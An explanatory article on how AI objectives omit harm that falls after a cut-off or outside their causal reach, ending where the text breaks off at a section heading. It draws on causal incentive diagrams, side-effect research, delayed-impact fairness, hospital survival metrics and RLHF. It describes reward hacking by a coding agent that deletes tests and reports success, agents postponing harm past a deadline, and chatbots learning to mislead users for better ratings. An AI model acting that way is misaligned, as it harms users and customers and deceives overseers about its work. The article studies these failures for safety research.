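# AI objectives that ignore harm after the task ends or beyond their causal reach

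## What does it mean for an objective to stop counting harm?

An AI system that learns or plans has an objective, the quantity its designers built or trained it to maximize. Every objective omits some consequences of the system's actions, because nobody can write down everything that matters. This becomes a problem when the omitted consequences include harm. An objective can omit harm that happens after it stops counting consequences, or harm that reaches people and things in ways that never affect the score. In both cases, the system has no reason to avoid the harm. Researchers discuss this problem under several names, including negative side effects, delayed impacts and negative externalities.

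*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), a position paper on how to govern what AI systems optimise, describes a coding agent told only to clean up a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. The agent deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. It may even have improved some superficial measure of cleanliness. Chang calls the case stylised but realistic. To extend the example, suppose the agent gets full marks for cleanliness and its task ends. Three weeks later, a programmer changes a function and breaks it. No test fails, because none remain, and the fault reaches customers.

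The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a *state*, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what happens next (here, the files and their contents). The agent takes an *action*, such as editing a file, deleting one or stopping, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, after each action. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard reinforcement learning textbook's description of rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time". A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the rewards added up in some way, and the objective is the return that a policy gets on average. An *episode* is one run of the task, from its start to the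 point where reward stops.

An optimiser here is anything that selects actions or policies by how well they score. This includes a system that searches for high-scoring actions and a training process that adjusts a system until its policy scores well. A system trained this way may never calculate a return, but its behaviour still reflects what the return left out, because training provided no signal to correct it.

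Deleting the tests changed the state, and the customers' trouble followed from that change under the transition rule, as any other consequence would. The world keeps moving through new states after the objective stops counting harm.

### Limits in time

How the rewards add up decides when the counting stops. The bluntest arrangement is a fixed cut-off at some step H:

G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H

The objective gives full weight to every reward up to step H and none to later rewards. With H = 500, a server crash at step 500 lowers the agent's return by whatever penalty the designer set, but the same crash at step 501 doesn't affect the return. A policy that causes the later crash therefore gets the same return as one that avoids it, and if the harmful policy also gains a fraction of a point elsewhere, the optimiser will prefer it.

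Discounting fades consequences out gradually. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Practitioners discount future rewards partly to keep the sum finite when a task has no natural end. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which practitioners treat as an effective horizon of 100 steps when γ = 0.99. This is a rule of thumb, since an event 100 steps away still carries about 37% of its full weight. A harm of size 1,000 that arrives after 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.000043, so it counts as a loss of roughly 0.04, which a gain of 0.05 today outweighs. The table gives the weight, at the moment of decision, of a harm of size 1,000 at other delays and discount factors.

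| Delay in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 904 | 990 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 366 | 905 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.043 | 368 |

A change in the third decimal place of γ moves the harm's weight in the objective from negligible to serious. The length of a step also depends on how often the agent acts. 1,000 steps take under 17 minutes for an agent that acts once a second and nearly three years for one that acts once a day, so the same γ can give a short time horizon in one application and a long one in another.

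In principle, a discounted objective is safer than a cut-off in one respect. The weight on later harm never quite reaches zero, so if two policies are otherwise exactly equal, the harmless one scores higher. In practice this gives little protection, because a learning system estimates returns from a limited number of noisy runs, and a difference of 0.04 easily disappears in the noise.

Many tasks have no fixed H. The episode and its reward end when the agent reaches a goal or declares itself finished, so the cut-off depends on what the agent does. Suppose an automatic check at step 50 would expose the missing tests. An agent that finishes at step 60 loses reward for the damage, but an agent that did the same damage and finishes at step 40 does not. Harm can therefore go uncounted even when nothing in the objective rewards it.

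The shortest horizon is one step (γ = 0), where only the immediate reward of each action counts. For example, a recommender might show whichever post the user is most likely to click right now, without accounting for the user's state of mind tomorrow. Some researchers deliberately use one-step training as a safety method.

A system's *planning horizon*, how far ahead it looks when it chooses, is separate from the cut-off and can be shorter or longer. A chess program may search ten moves ahead although its objective counts only the result of the whole game. A language model may be able to state correctly that deleting the tests will cause trouble next month, but give that forecast no weight because the score it optimises is final this afternoon.

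### Limits in causal reach

Extending the period over which an objective counts consequences fixes only some of its omissions. Chang distinguishes this period from the set of people for whom the objective counts consequences. For example, a social media platform that maximises engagement counts what a user clicks today but leaves out that user's cognitive health years from now. It also leaves out people who never use the platform but suffer from the misinformation on it. Counting consequences for another decade would not include these people, who may be harmed the same afternoon.

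A causal influence diagram can describe this second limit precisely. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what a system stands to gain from influencing. A diagram consists of boxes, called nodes, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes stand for the scores whose sum it maximises, and the remaining nodes stand for events and facts in the world. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it chooses, while any other arrow means that one thing directly influences another. No arrows leave a utility node. The *causal reach* of an objective is the set of consequences from which a chain of arrows leads to a score.

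The repository makes a small diagram with one decision, *edits*, and two branches:

edits → number of files → score

edits → tests deleted → undetected fault → customers' losses

Both branches start at the same decision, and no arrow crosses from the lower one to the upper one. The agent chooses its edits by calculating the expected score of each option, which depends only on how the edits affect the number of files. The customers' losses don't enter the calculation, so even if they were a million times larger, every option would keep the same score. The timing of the losses doesn't matter either, because the same option would still score highest if the fault hit the customers one second after the deletion, long before the episode ends.

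Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a system as having an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. They show that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the choice does not affect illness. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are not affected by the choice and do not affect test results.

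Customers' losses are more at risk than paper reviews because the agent's decision can affect them. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may affect a variable in some particular way even though the variable has no path to the score. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), calls this an *impact incentive*. One exists when every optimal policy pushes a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it, by more than a chosen threshold. The graph permits an impact incentive whenever the variable and the score are both downstream of the decision. The repository diagram meets that condition, so its structure allows every optimal policy to cause the losses even though the agent gains nothing from them.

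Cutting a causal path out of an objective removes both the system's incentive to use that path and the objective's sensitivity to harm along it. In a recommender that maximises clicks, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system can gain by changing opinions, perhaps with posts that stir strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. But opinions may still shift as a by-product of the posts the system shows, and the score no longer reflects that shift. Carey therefore recommends this design where the worry is deliberate manipulation, and a penalty for departing from a baseline where the worry is the change itself. However, the penalty creates a new path from opinions to the score, which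 gives the system a reason to control opinions to keep them from changing.

A fixed cut-off can be shown in the same kind of diagram, with a node for the state of the world at every step and a utility node for every reward up to step H. States after H have no arrow to any utility node, so harm after the cut-off is one case of harm outside causal reach. Discounting is harder to represent. Harm at step 1,000 still has a path to the score, but the diagram cannot show that the path carries a weight of 0.000043. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend only on which arrows exist and cannot compare the strength of incentives.

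What a diagram shows about incentives also depends on where the person drawing it puts the boundary of the agent. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The next state of the world lies on the path from decision to score if the agent is the whole program and its score is the true reward. It is not on the path if the agent is only the inner routine that picks the highest estimate, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. The program is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to reward. A missing path is good evidence of a missing incentive only if the diagram includes whatever did the optimising, which for a trained system includes the training process.

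### Three faults that look alike

Researchers worried about uncounted harm well before modern machine learning. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steam roller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. To prevent such harm, the paper proposes adding two constraints to the planner, the program that assembles a sequence of actions to reach a goal. *Dont-disturb* forbids every action in the plan from making a protected condition false if it was true at the start. *Restore* only requires that the condition be true again when the plan is complete. *Dont-disturb* takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over *restore*. For example, if the protected condition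 is that no file may be deleted unless a copy exists on tape, a planner considering a deletion can archive the file first or look for another way to free the space.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) popularised the term "negative side effects" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists it as the first of five research problems. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list every such object in advance. They write that an objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the others, and that the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at the task.

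Amodei and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of accident, which matters for any repair. Some accidents come from a wrong objective and would happen "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Others happen under a right objective because the system has poor beliefs about the world. Late or indirect harm requires a further distinction, because an objective can include a term for harm but define harm too narrowly. These faults are hard to tell apart from the outside, since in each case somebody finds damage after the agent has finished, and the agent gave no sign of trying to prevent it.

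When an objective does not count a harm, the remedy is to change the objective by moving the cut-off, raising γ, or adding a term through which the harm affects the score. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which is the best policy if the objective is travel time. They attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model. Their notion of incomplete knowledge covers both ignorance of what will happen and ignorance that people mind, which makes it too broad for choosing a remedy. Better prediction would not help here, because a car that predicted the splash perfectly would still drive through the puddle to save time.

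The same survey also describes the opposite fault. Self-driving cars in Boston had instructions not to run into obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that refused to move from the road. The objective was fine, but the cars' software lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds, which the developers later added. When a planner does not predict a harm, it needs a better model of the world, a longer planning horizon or more data from the places where it works. A heavier penalty does not help, because the planner multiplies the penalty by the probability it assigns to the harm, and the result is zero if that probability is zero.

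A simple way to tell these two faults apart is to give the agent a correct forecast of the damage. If it then acts differently, the problem was foresight. If it acts as before, the problem is in the objective, and someone has to read the objective to see whether its term for harm is missing, has too little weight, or returns zero.

When an objective's harm term returns zero despite later harm, this suggests a problem with how the objective defines harm. Weld and Etzioni's planner, for example, checks the constraint dont-disturb after each action and restore after the last one, then checks nothing more. This misses no harm under their assumptions that the agent knows the world completely and is the only cause of change in it, because nothing changes after the agent stops. On a real highway, traffic continues after a repair is finished. A patch that holds until the plan is complete and then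 collapses under the first lorry satisfies both constraints, even if the planner could have predicted when it would collapse. A larger penalty or a better forecast would not fix this. The definition of harm has to change, in either the period it covers or the course of events with which it compares the outcome.

Fixing one fault can also expose another. Suppose that after the first disaster, the repository's owner adds a penalty for every failing test. The objective now counts harm to the code, and the agent can predict which edits would make a test fail. But the agent deletes the tests again, because a deleted test cannot fail and so incurs no penalty.

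## Why does a cut-off lead to harm when nothing rewards harm?

A cut-off changes which option scores best, and that option often does damage later. This happens through indifference, run-down and displacement.

The server crash at step 501 happens through *indifference*. A loss after the cut-off can't lower an option's score, so any earlier gain outweighs it. Harmful options will usually come out on top more often than harmless ones, because precautions such as backing up a file or asking its owner take time before the cut-off, while their benefit may come only afterwards. An optimiser that gains from every second it saves will systematically drop such precautions.

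*Run-down* affects anything the agent could have kept for later. It also occurs in what economists call finite-horizon consumption problems, in which a person has a fixed stock of wealth, lives for a known number of periods and benefits from spending in each one. The best plan leaves nothing at the end, because spending any remainder in the last period would increase the total benefit. With a stock of 100, ten periods, no interest or discounting, and diminishing returns to spending within a period, the best plan spends 10 in each period and finishes at zero. People often leave something because they care about their heirs. A designer can likewise add a score for whatever remains, but a plain cut-off doesn't include one.

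A cut-off also leads an optimiser to use up stocks that renew themselves. A forest that grows by 5% a year could supply timber forever, but the highest-scoring plan fells every tree in the last year before the cut-off. Neglect can begin well before the end. If servicing a machine lowers reward at first and takes 20 steps to make up the loss, the optimiser stops servicing it 20 steps before the cut-off. Discounting can empty a stock even without a cut-off. Suppose each unit of timber gives the same reward and γ is 0.9 per year. A unit left standing becomes 1.05 units next year, which count for 0.945 today, so felling everything now scores higher. With γ = 0.99, the same unit counts for about 1.04, so waiting scores higher. The stock can also be intangible, such as users' trust or the readability of a codebase.

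*Displacement* occurs when the objective counts a harm only until the cut-off. The optimiser can protect its score by preventing the harm or by delaying it past the cut-off, and it picks whichever takes less effort. Similarly, a roofer whose guarantee runs for five years can honour it with a repair that lasts six. Unlike an indifferent agent, which has no reason to influence the harm at all, this optimiser has a reason to control when it happens. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the date of the harm lies on a path from the decision to the score, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on that date.

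### One task under three objectives

Suppose an agent can do a job carefully for a score of 8 or quickly for a score of 10. The quick method causes a loss of 50 at step 8, but the agent can give up one point to postpone that loss to step 12. The table shows the total for each method under three objectives that differ only in how long they count harm.

| Method | Harm not counted | Harm counted to step 10 | Harm counted to step 12 |
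|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Quick, loss at step 8 | **10** | −40 | −40 |
| Quick, loss postponed to step 12 | 9 | **9** | −41 |

When the objective ignores harm, the quick method scores two points more than the careful method. When the objective counts harm up to step 10, the quick method's score falls to −40, but the agent can still outscore the careful method by giving up some points to delay the harm past step 10. The careful method scores highest only when the objective counts harm up to step 12 or later.

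The middle objective leads to the worst outcome of the three. The total, including the postponed loss, is −41, compared with −40 for an agent whose objective had no harm term. A penalty with too short a window can therefore be slightly worse than no penalty, because the agent uses resources to delay the harm, which still occurs. The designer would also see no harm recorded at step 10.

Discounting produces the same pattern without a sharp cut-off. If the method scores count in full and each loss is multiplied by γ for every step of delay, the quick method scores highest at γ = 0.5, with about 9.8. At γ = 0.7 the postponed version scores highest, with about 8.3, and the plain quick method drops to 7.1. At γ = 0.9 both quick methods score below zero and the careful one scores highest.

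### When an incomplete objective is sure to do damage

It is easy to choose numbers like these that lead to harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when an incomplete objective is certain to make things worse. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world. A state s = (s₁, …, s_L) gives the level of each attribute, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each one. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

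A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are feasible. C rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, the robot can increase one attribute only by decreasing another. No attribute i can fall below its minimum, bᵢ. The robot starts from an initial state and moves through feasible states. Its objective either reaches the highest value the constraint allows or grows without limit. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot searches.

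One example is a system that ranks online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer's objective covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this objective, utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

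Suppose the system's four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, with revenue and engagement listed first, for a utility of 16, and none can go below zero. As the robot shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. The robot's own score is still rising at that point, so it continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

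Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its minimum, because keeping one any higher would use resources that could have raised the robot's score. They add that this outcome may not be bad, since the minimum could be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the condition under which optimisation is guaranteed to do serious damage. The guarantee is that, for any level of utility u, however low, optimisation will push utility down to u or below in the long run, whichever attributes the designer mentioned, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The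 condition rules out a world in which ever more advertising revenue could make up for ever less well-being.

They also give a condition that is easier to check. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the utility it adds per unit of budget, or ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ. The set is compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the budget used by each extra unit of an attribute stays above some positive minimum, and each attribute's sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity can shrink because extra units add less utility or because they use more budget.

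Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not apply the theorem to cut-offs, but it extends to them if the attributes are periods of time. Let s₁ be how well things go in period 1, s₂ in period 2 and so on, and let the objective include only the periods up to H. Because the attributes already cover calendar time, the robot's path has to represent a series of better and better plans, found by training or search. Read this way, the first theorem describes run-down, with every period after the cut-off ending at its lowest possible value. Postponing a loss from step 8 to step 12, past the cut-off, raises an attribute that the objective includes and lowers one that it leaves out.

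Whether the conditions hold depends on the task. Periods share a budget when they draw on the same limited resource, such as a fuel tank or a forest. A solar panel's output today takes nothing from tomorrow's, so those periods don't share one, and some uses of resources, such as training staff, improve both the present and the future. Without a shared budget, the theorem gives no reason to expect damage, but an AI that is indifferent to damage can still cause it as a by-product.

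Diminishing returns are plausible for welfare over time, as few people would accept a ruined decade for any amount of pleasure this afternoon. But the guarantee fails if the designer simply adds up welfare across periods and the agent can move it between them one for one, because shifting ten units from next year to this year leaves the total unchanged. The floor is very low for irreversible harms such as deaths and leaked secrets, and much higher for a deleted file that somebody can restore from a backup in an hour.

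Complete optimisation is the least realistic assumption. Training usually stops well short of the best possible score, and in the content example, stopping early would have raised utility from 16 to 20. In testing, a weak optimiser can therefore look beneficial even though a stronger one with the same objective does damage. The model also works only with a finite number of attributes, so an open-ended future has to end at some point or be grouped into a finite number of periods.

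In one of the paper's remedies, the person gives the robot a revised objective at regular intervals. This works less well when the missing attributes lie in the future, since someone who revises the objective at step 10 hasn't yet seen the loss at step 12.

### Loans that look fair on the day

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) gives an early formal case of delayed harm from a static objective. It models a bank that uses credit scores to decide who gets loans. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, each with its own distribution of scores. A policy sets the fraction of applicants who get loans at each score within each group. Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at score x, and averaging these changes shows whether the policy raised or lowered a group's mean score.

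The bank's objective may include profit and a fairness rule such as demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates in both groups. Neither depends on Δ. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank equalises approval rates by lending to people in group B with a 60% chance of repaying, those borrowers lose 15 points each on average (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150). Approval rates are equal on the day of the decision, but the harm appears months later, in the group the rule is meant to help.

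The paper's *outcome curve* shows when one fairness criterion serves a group better than another. Experiments on FICO credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory under several assumptions about the bank's profit and the change in scores. The analysis covers a single round of lending, although the mathematics doesn't rule out repeated rounds.

Repeated rejections can cause a different harm. *FairSense* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a rejected applicant tries other lenders, and each lender's credit check lowers the applicant's score, making another rejection more likely. A group that starts with lower scores can fall further behind even if the system satisfied demographic parity at launch. Lending too freely and lending too cautiously can both cause delayed harm, so a bank can't avoid it just by moving the approval threshold in one direction.

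Changing the objective is possible if someone can measure the later effects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* discusses directly maximising a group's score improvement while protecting the bank's profit, but assumes that Δ is available. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a search for the most accurate classifier that satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0, where θ is the classifier's parameters and g measures unfairness in delayed impact. The method relies on a measure of how an earlier model's decisions affected people, so someone must first deploy a model and wait.

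### Deaths around day 30

The bank in these models never tries to delay harm. To demonstrate displacement, researchers need evidence that somebody did. Cardiac surgery offers a possible test because health authorities judge hospitals by the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. If clinicians keep some dying patients alive until the 30 days are over, deaths should jump shortly afterward. The worry is that these patients endure weeks of intensive care that they or their families would have refused, not that they die later.

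Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery*, looked for such a jump in 595,089 American hospital admissions for major cardiac surgery between 2005 and 2009. For each day after the operation, they calculated the hazard, which is the risk of dying in hospital that day among patients still under observation. They then used joinpoint regression, which estimates from the data where a trend changes, and found changes at day 6 and day 30. According to HCPLive's *Are 30 Day Survival Measures Related to Spikes in Mortality*, the hazard shifted 35% more between days 30 and 31 than between any other two consecutive days.

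The change at day 6 is easy to explain, because most patients who recover normally have gone home by then. Maxwell and colleagues found no clear medical reason for the rise at day 30 and suggested that the quality metric might have influenced clinicians. Their 95% confidence interval for the timing of that rise runs from day 20 to day 35, so it could also have begun well before the deadline.

Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about the 30-day metric in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*. They analysed 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011, and no hospital's death rate rose by a statistically significant amount from days 26–30 to days 31–35. They also cite a 2017 study in which Hua and colleagues found no rise in deaths just after day 30 among coronary bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts.

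The hospital-by-hospital result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Qiu and colleagues say they compared daily death rates in the two periods using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values. If each test compared five daily rates with five others, the smallest possible p-value was 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every later day was worse than every earlier one. Their threshold, after correcting for the number of hospitals, was 0.00029. In that case, no hospital could have shown a significant difference. The survival curve for all patients together is more informative, and it shows no dramatic drop around day 30. But it combines every kind of surgery, so it could hide an effect confined to cardiac patients.

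Clinicians disagree about the incentive. Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues (2015), in *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures*, summarise objections to two mortality measures for coronary bypass surgery endorsed by the National Quality Forum, an American standards body. Some objectors argued that hospitals could keep patients alive until day 31 and only then move them to palliative care. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons replied that its measure counts every death before discharge, however late, as well as deaths outside hospital up to day 30. A team therefore gains nothing by keeping a patient alive on the ward until day 31. The measure still misses the death of a patient who goes to a nursing home on day 35 and dies there on day 40.

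Deaths can also shift from the hospital stay to the period after discharge. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study by Baker and colleagues of mortality after hospitals' results became public. For most conditions, mortality in hospital fell while mortality soon after discharge rose. This is consistent with public reporting having shifted deaths past discharge, but hospitals that sent sick patients home earlier for other reasons would produce the same figures.

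Direct evidence of intent comes from one hospital. Regulators judge American transplant programmes by the share of patients alive a year after the operation. ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* describes recordings from a heart transplant team at Newark Beth Israel who believed a patient would never wake up but wanted to keep him alive because of the programme's survival rate. Federal inspectors later concluded that the hospital had kept him alive for a year to improve that rate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Newark Beth Israel put patients in ‘immediate jeopardy,’ CMS says*. The hospital disputed their finding that patients had been in immediate jeopardy.

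The practice doesn't appear to be widespread, at least in liver transplantation. In *Mortality around the One-Year Survival Metric*, Blebea, Chatterjee and colleagues found no dip in deaths just before the first anniversary of a liver transplant and no significant rise in the 30 days after it, although deaths tended to increase in the first 14 days. Displacement clearly can happen under a survival metric, but the claim that it shifts national death rates after cardiac surgery rests mainly on one suggestive study.

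### Does a longer horizon suffice?

One remedy is to move the cut-off later, which would count many more deaths after some operations. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, a study of cancer surgery in Japan, found that a 30-day window captured only 38.7% of surgery-related deaths after removal of the oesophagus and 53.3% after removal of the right side of the colon. Windows of 120 to 150 days captured at least 90%. But a longer window may not change how hospitals are rated, as *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* (Mittel, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found for bypass surgery in New York.

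If an agent can postpone harm, how late the cut-off needs to be depends on how much each step of delay lowers the agent's score. In the three-method example, four steps of delay lower the score by one point, or 0.25 per step. Suppose the agent can delay the loss further at the same rate. With a cut-off at step 12, it pushes the loss to step 13, scores 8.75 and now beats the careful method. Postponement stops winning only when the cut-off reaches step 15. If each step of delay lowers the score by 0.01, the cut-off has to reach step 207, and if delay doesn't lower the score at all, no finite cut-off is late enough.

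A longer horizon doesn't stop the stock from being used up either. Extending the consumption problem from 10 periods to 20 halves the spending in each period, but the stock still reaches zero at the end.

A long horizon in the objective also doesn't help if the system fails to learn from it. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, trained agents on simulated careers in which hard work pays immediately but wears the body out. One agent is a bricklayer who divides time among seven activities and chooses how hard to work over a career of 49 yearly steps. The best-paid activity also does the most damage. If its average share of the bricklayer's time over five years drops below 15%, the career ends early because the worker no longer fills the role. The agent cannot observe its damage directly and learns about the early exit only by experiencing it.

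The training algorithm was PPO, a standard method that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. Returns were not discounted, so the objective gave full weight to every year up to age 65. Even so, no agent finished its career, and the average exit age was 27.8. Maass and Janzen then let training continue past the point where the career would have ended, and applied a penalty for each year below the required share. The average exit age fell to 24.7. It also fell in a simulated basketball career of 20 seasons, from 22.6 to 21.2.

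Maass and Janzen describe this as a lower completion rate, but completion was already zero, so the measured change is in career length. They blame the penalty, which did not keep the policy near any positive share of the main activity. As they define it, the penalty is the same whether the share is 14% or zero, so an agent well below the threshold does not reduce its penalty by moving part of the way back. The agents with longer training runs also learned from simulated experience and faced a penalty instead of an exit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

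Fixing the division of time in advance, so that the agent learned only how hard to work, got every bricklayer to 65, even without the extended training runs. However, eight of the ten agents worked at full effort from the first year and slowed down only as their bodies gave out. They finished with 0.52 of the body's original condition, compared with 0.79 under the best schedule. Their final condition was the same whether they trained on 13, 20, 30 or 49 years of the career.

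The agents settled into this pattern within the first 1% of training. At the start of a career there is no damage yet, so extra effort immediately brings more reward, and early updates favour it before the later losses have much influence. Maass and Janzen prove in a simplified model that the first update points towards high effort on average when the immediate gain exceeds a bound on the later loss. That bound grows with the horizon, so the proof covers only horizons up to a certain length. The basketball career exceeds that length, and four of the ten agents trained on it settled into the pattern. A longer horizon may therefore weaken the tendency towards early effort, although with ten agents in each environment the difference could be chance (p = 0.17).

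Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last year and evaluates every state on a grid, found the gentler bricklaying schedule in under two hours on one processor. Unlike PPO, it had the simulator's exact rules and full access to the hidden damage. The agents failed because of what they could observe and how they learned, and moving the cut-off beyond age 65 would not correct that. Both careers run on the same simulation engine, and Maass and Janzen leave open whether other penalties or learning algorithms would do better.

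## What goes wrong when people rate an AI before the consequences arrive?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, and people usually give those opinions before they have acted on the answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters first compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A common model of their choices is

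P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the value the rater sees in a response, β measures how reliably the rater picks the more valuable one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts these preferences for responses nobody has rated. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot.

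This method ignores whatever happens after the exchange ends. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which television to buy, gives the answer five stars and orders the television an hour later. If the television turns out to be the wrong one, the five-star rating will already be in the training data.

Unlike a plain cut-off at step H, this one doesn't ignore the future completely. A rater who expects the advice to cause trouble can mark it down, so later harm counts as far as the rater foresees it. But the rater's forecast rests largely on what the chatbot has just told them. A causal diagram of the exchange has two branches:

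answer → user's expectations → rating

answer → user's purchase → how the purchase turns out

People rate the chatbot before they find out how the purchase turns out, so the outcome can't affect the rating. The chatbot can therefore score higher by raising expectations, whether or not the purchase meets them.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call a rating of this kind foresight feedback. They propose replacing it with hindsight feedback, which a rater gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. In their model, the conversation ends at step k and the user then acts for N more steps. The user's utility is the discounted value of that period:

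U = γᵏr(s_k, a_k) + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺr(s_{k+N}, a_{k+N})

Here r is how much the user values taking action a in state s. The user leaves the conversation in a state of mind z, which includes everything they now believe. Let EU(s, z) be the utility they can expect if the world is really in state s and they act on z. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from P(s | w)

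where b is the user's own belief about the world. P comes from a *world model*, a system that simulates what would happen, using its own information w. The state of mind z appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does next. In the foresight value it also determines which world the user expects to do it in, and that gives the chatbot a way to raise its score without improving anything.

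For example, suppose the user needs an 8K screen and none of the three televisions on offer has one. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that television A has an 8K screen and leaves the user 90% sure of it, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 because the television is unsuitable. An honest chatbot leads the user to buy nothing, which is worth 0 either way, so it scores lower than the lying chatbot on foresight feedback and higher on hindsight feedback.

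This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people start aiming at it. If exaggerated answers get better ratings, training makes them more common, even if the chatbot has no intention to deceive. A rater could try to predict later consequences before approving, as some safety proposals require, but the forecast would still depend on what the chatbot had disclosed.

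Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people come to harm to collect their ratings would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. The chatbot gives its advice, a simulated user makes a decision, the world model predicts the result, and a judge rates the exchange after seeing that result. Training then works as in ordinary RLHF. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulated result.

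Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even when the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. That removes the chatbot's reason to mislead, but the errors can still do harm. If the world model always overrates one brand of television, a chatbot can score higher by steering users towards that brand.

The simulation also has to stop after some number of steps, N. If the value of each step varies by at most 1, leaving out everything after step N can distort a comparison between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, that is about 36 for N = 100 and about 0.004 for N = 1,000. Liang and colleagues use this bound to show that hindsight ratings can come as close as desired to the ratings of someone who sees the whole future, and they treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N = 0. The proof assumes that raters choose according to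 the logistic model above and that the user discounts the future. Harm can still occur after step N, and harm to anyone but the user isn't counted, however large N is.

### Shoppers, diners and students

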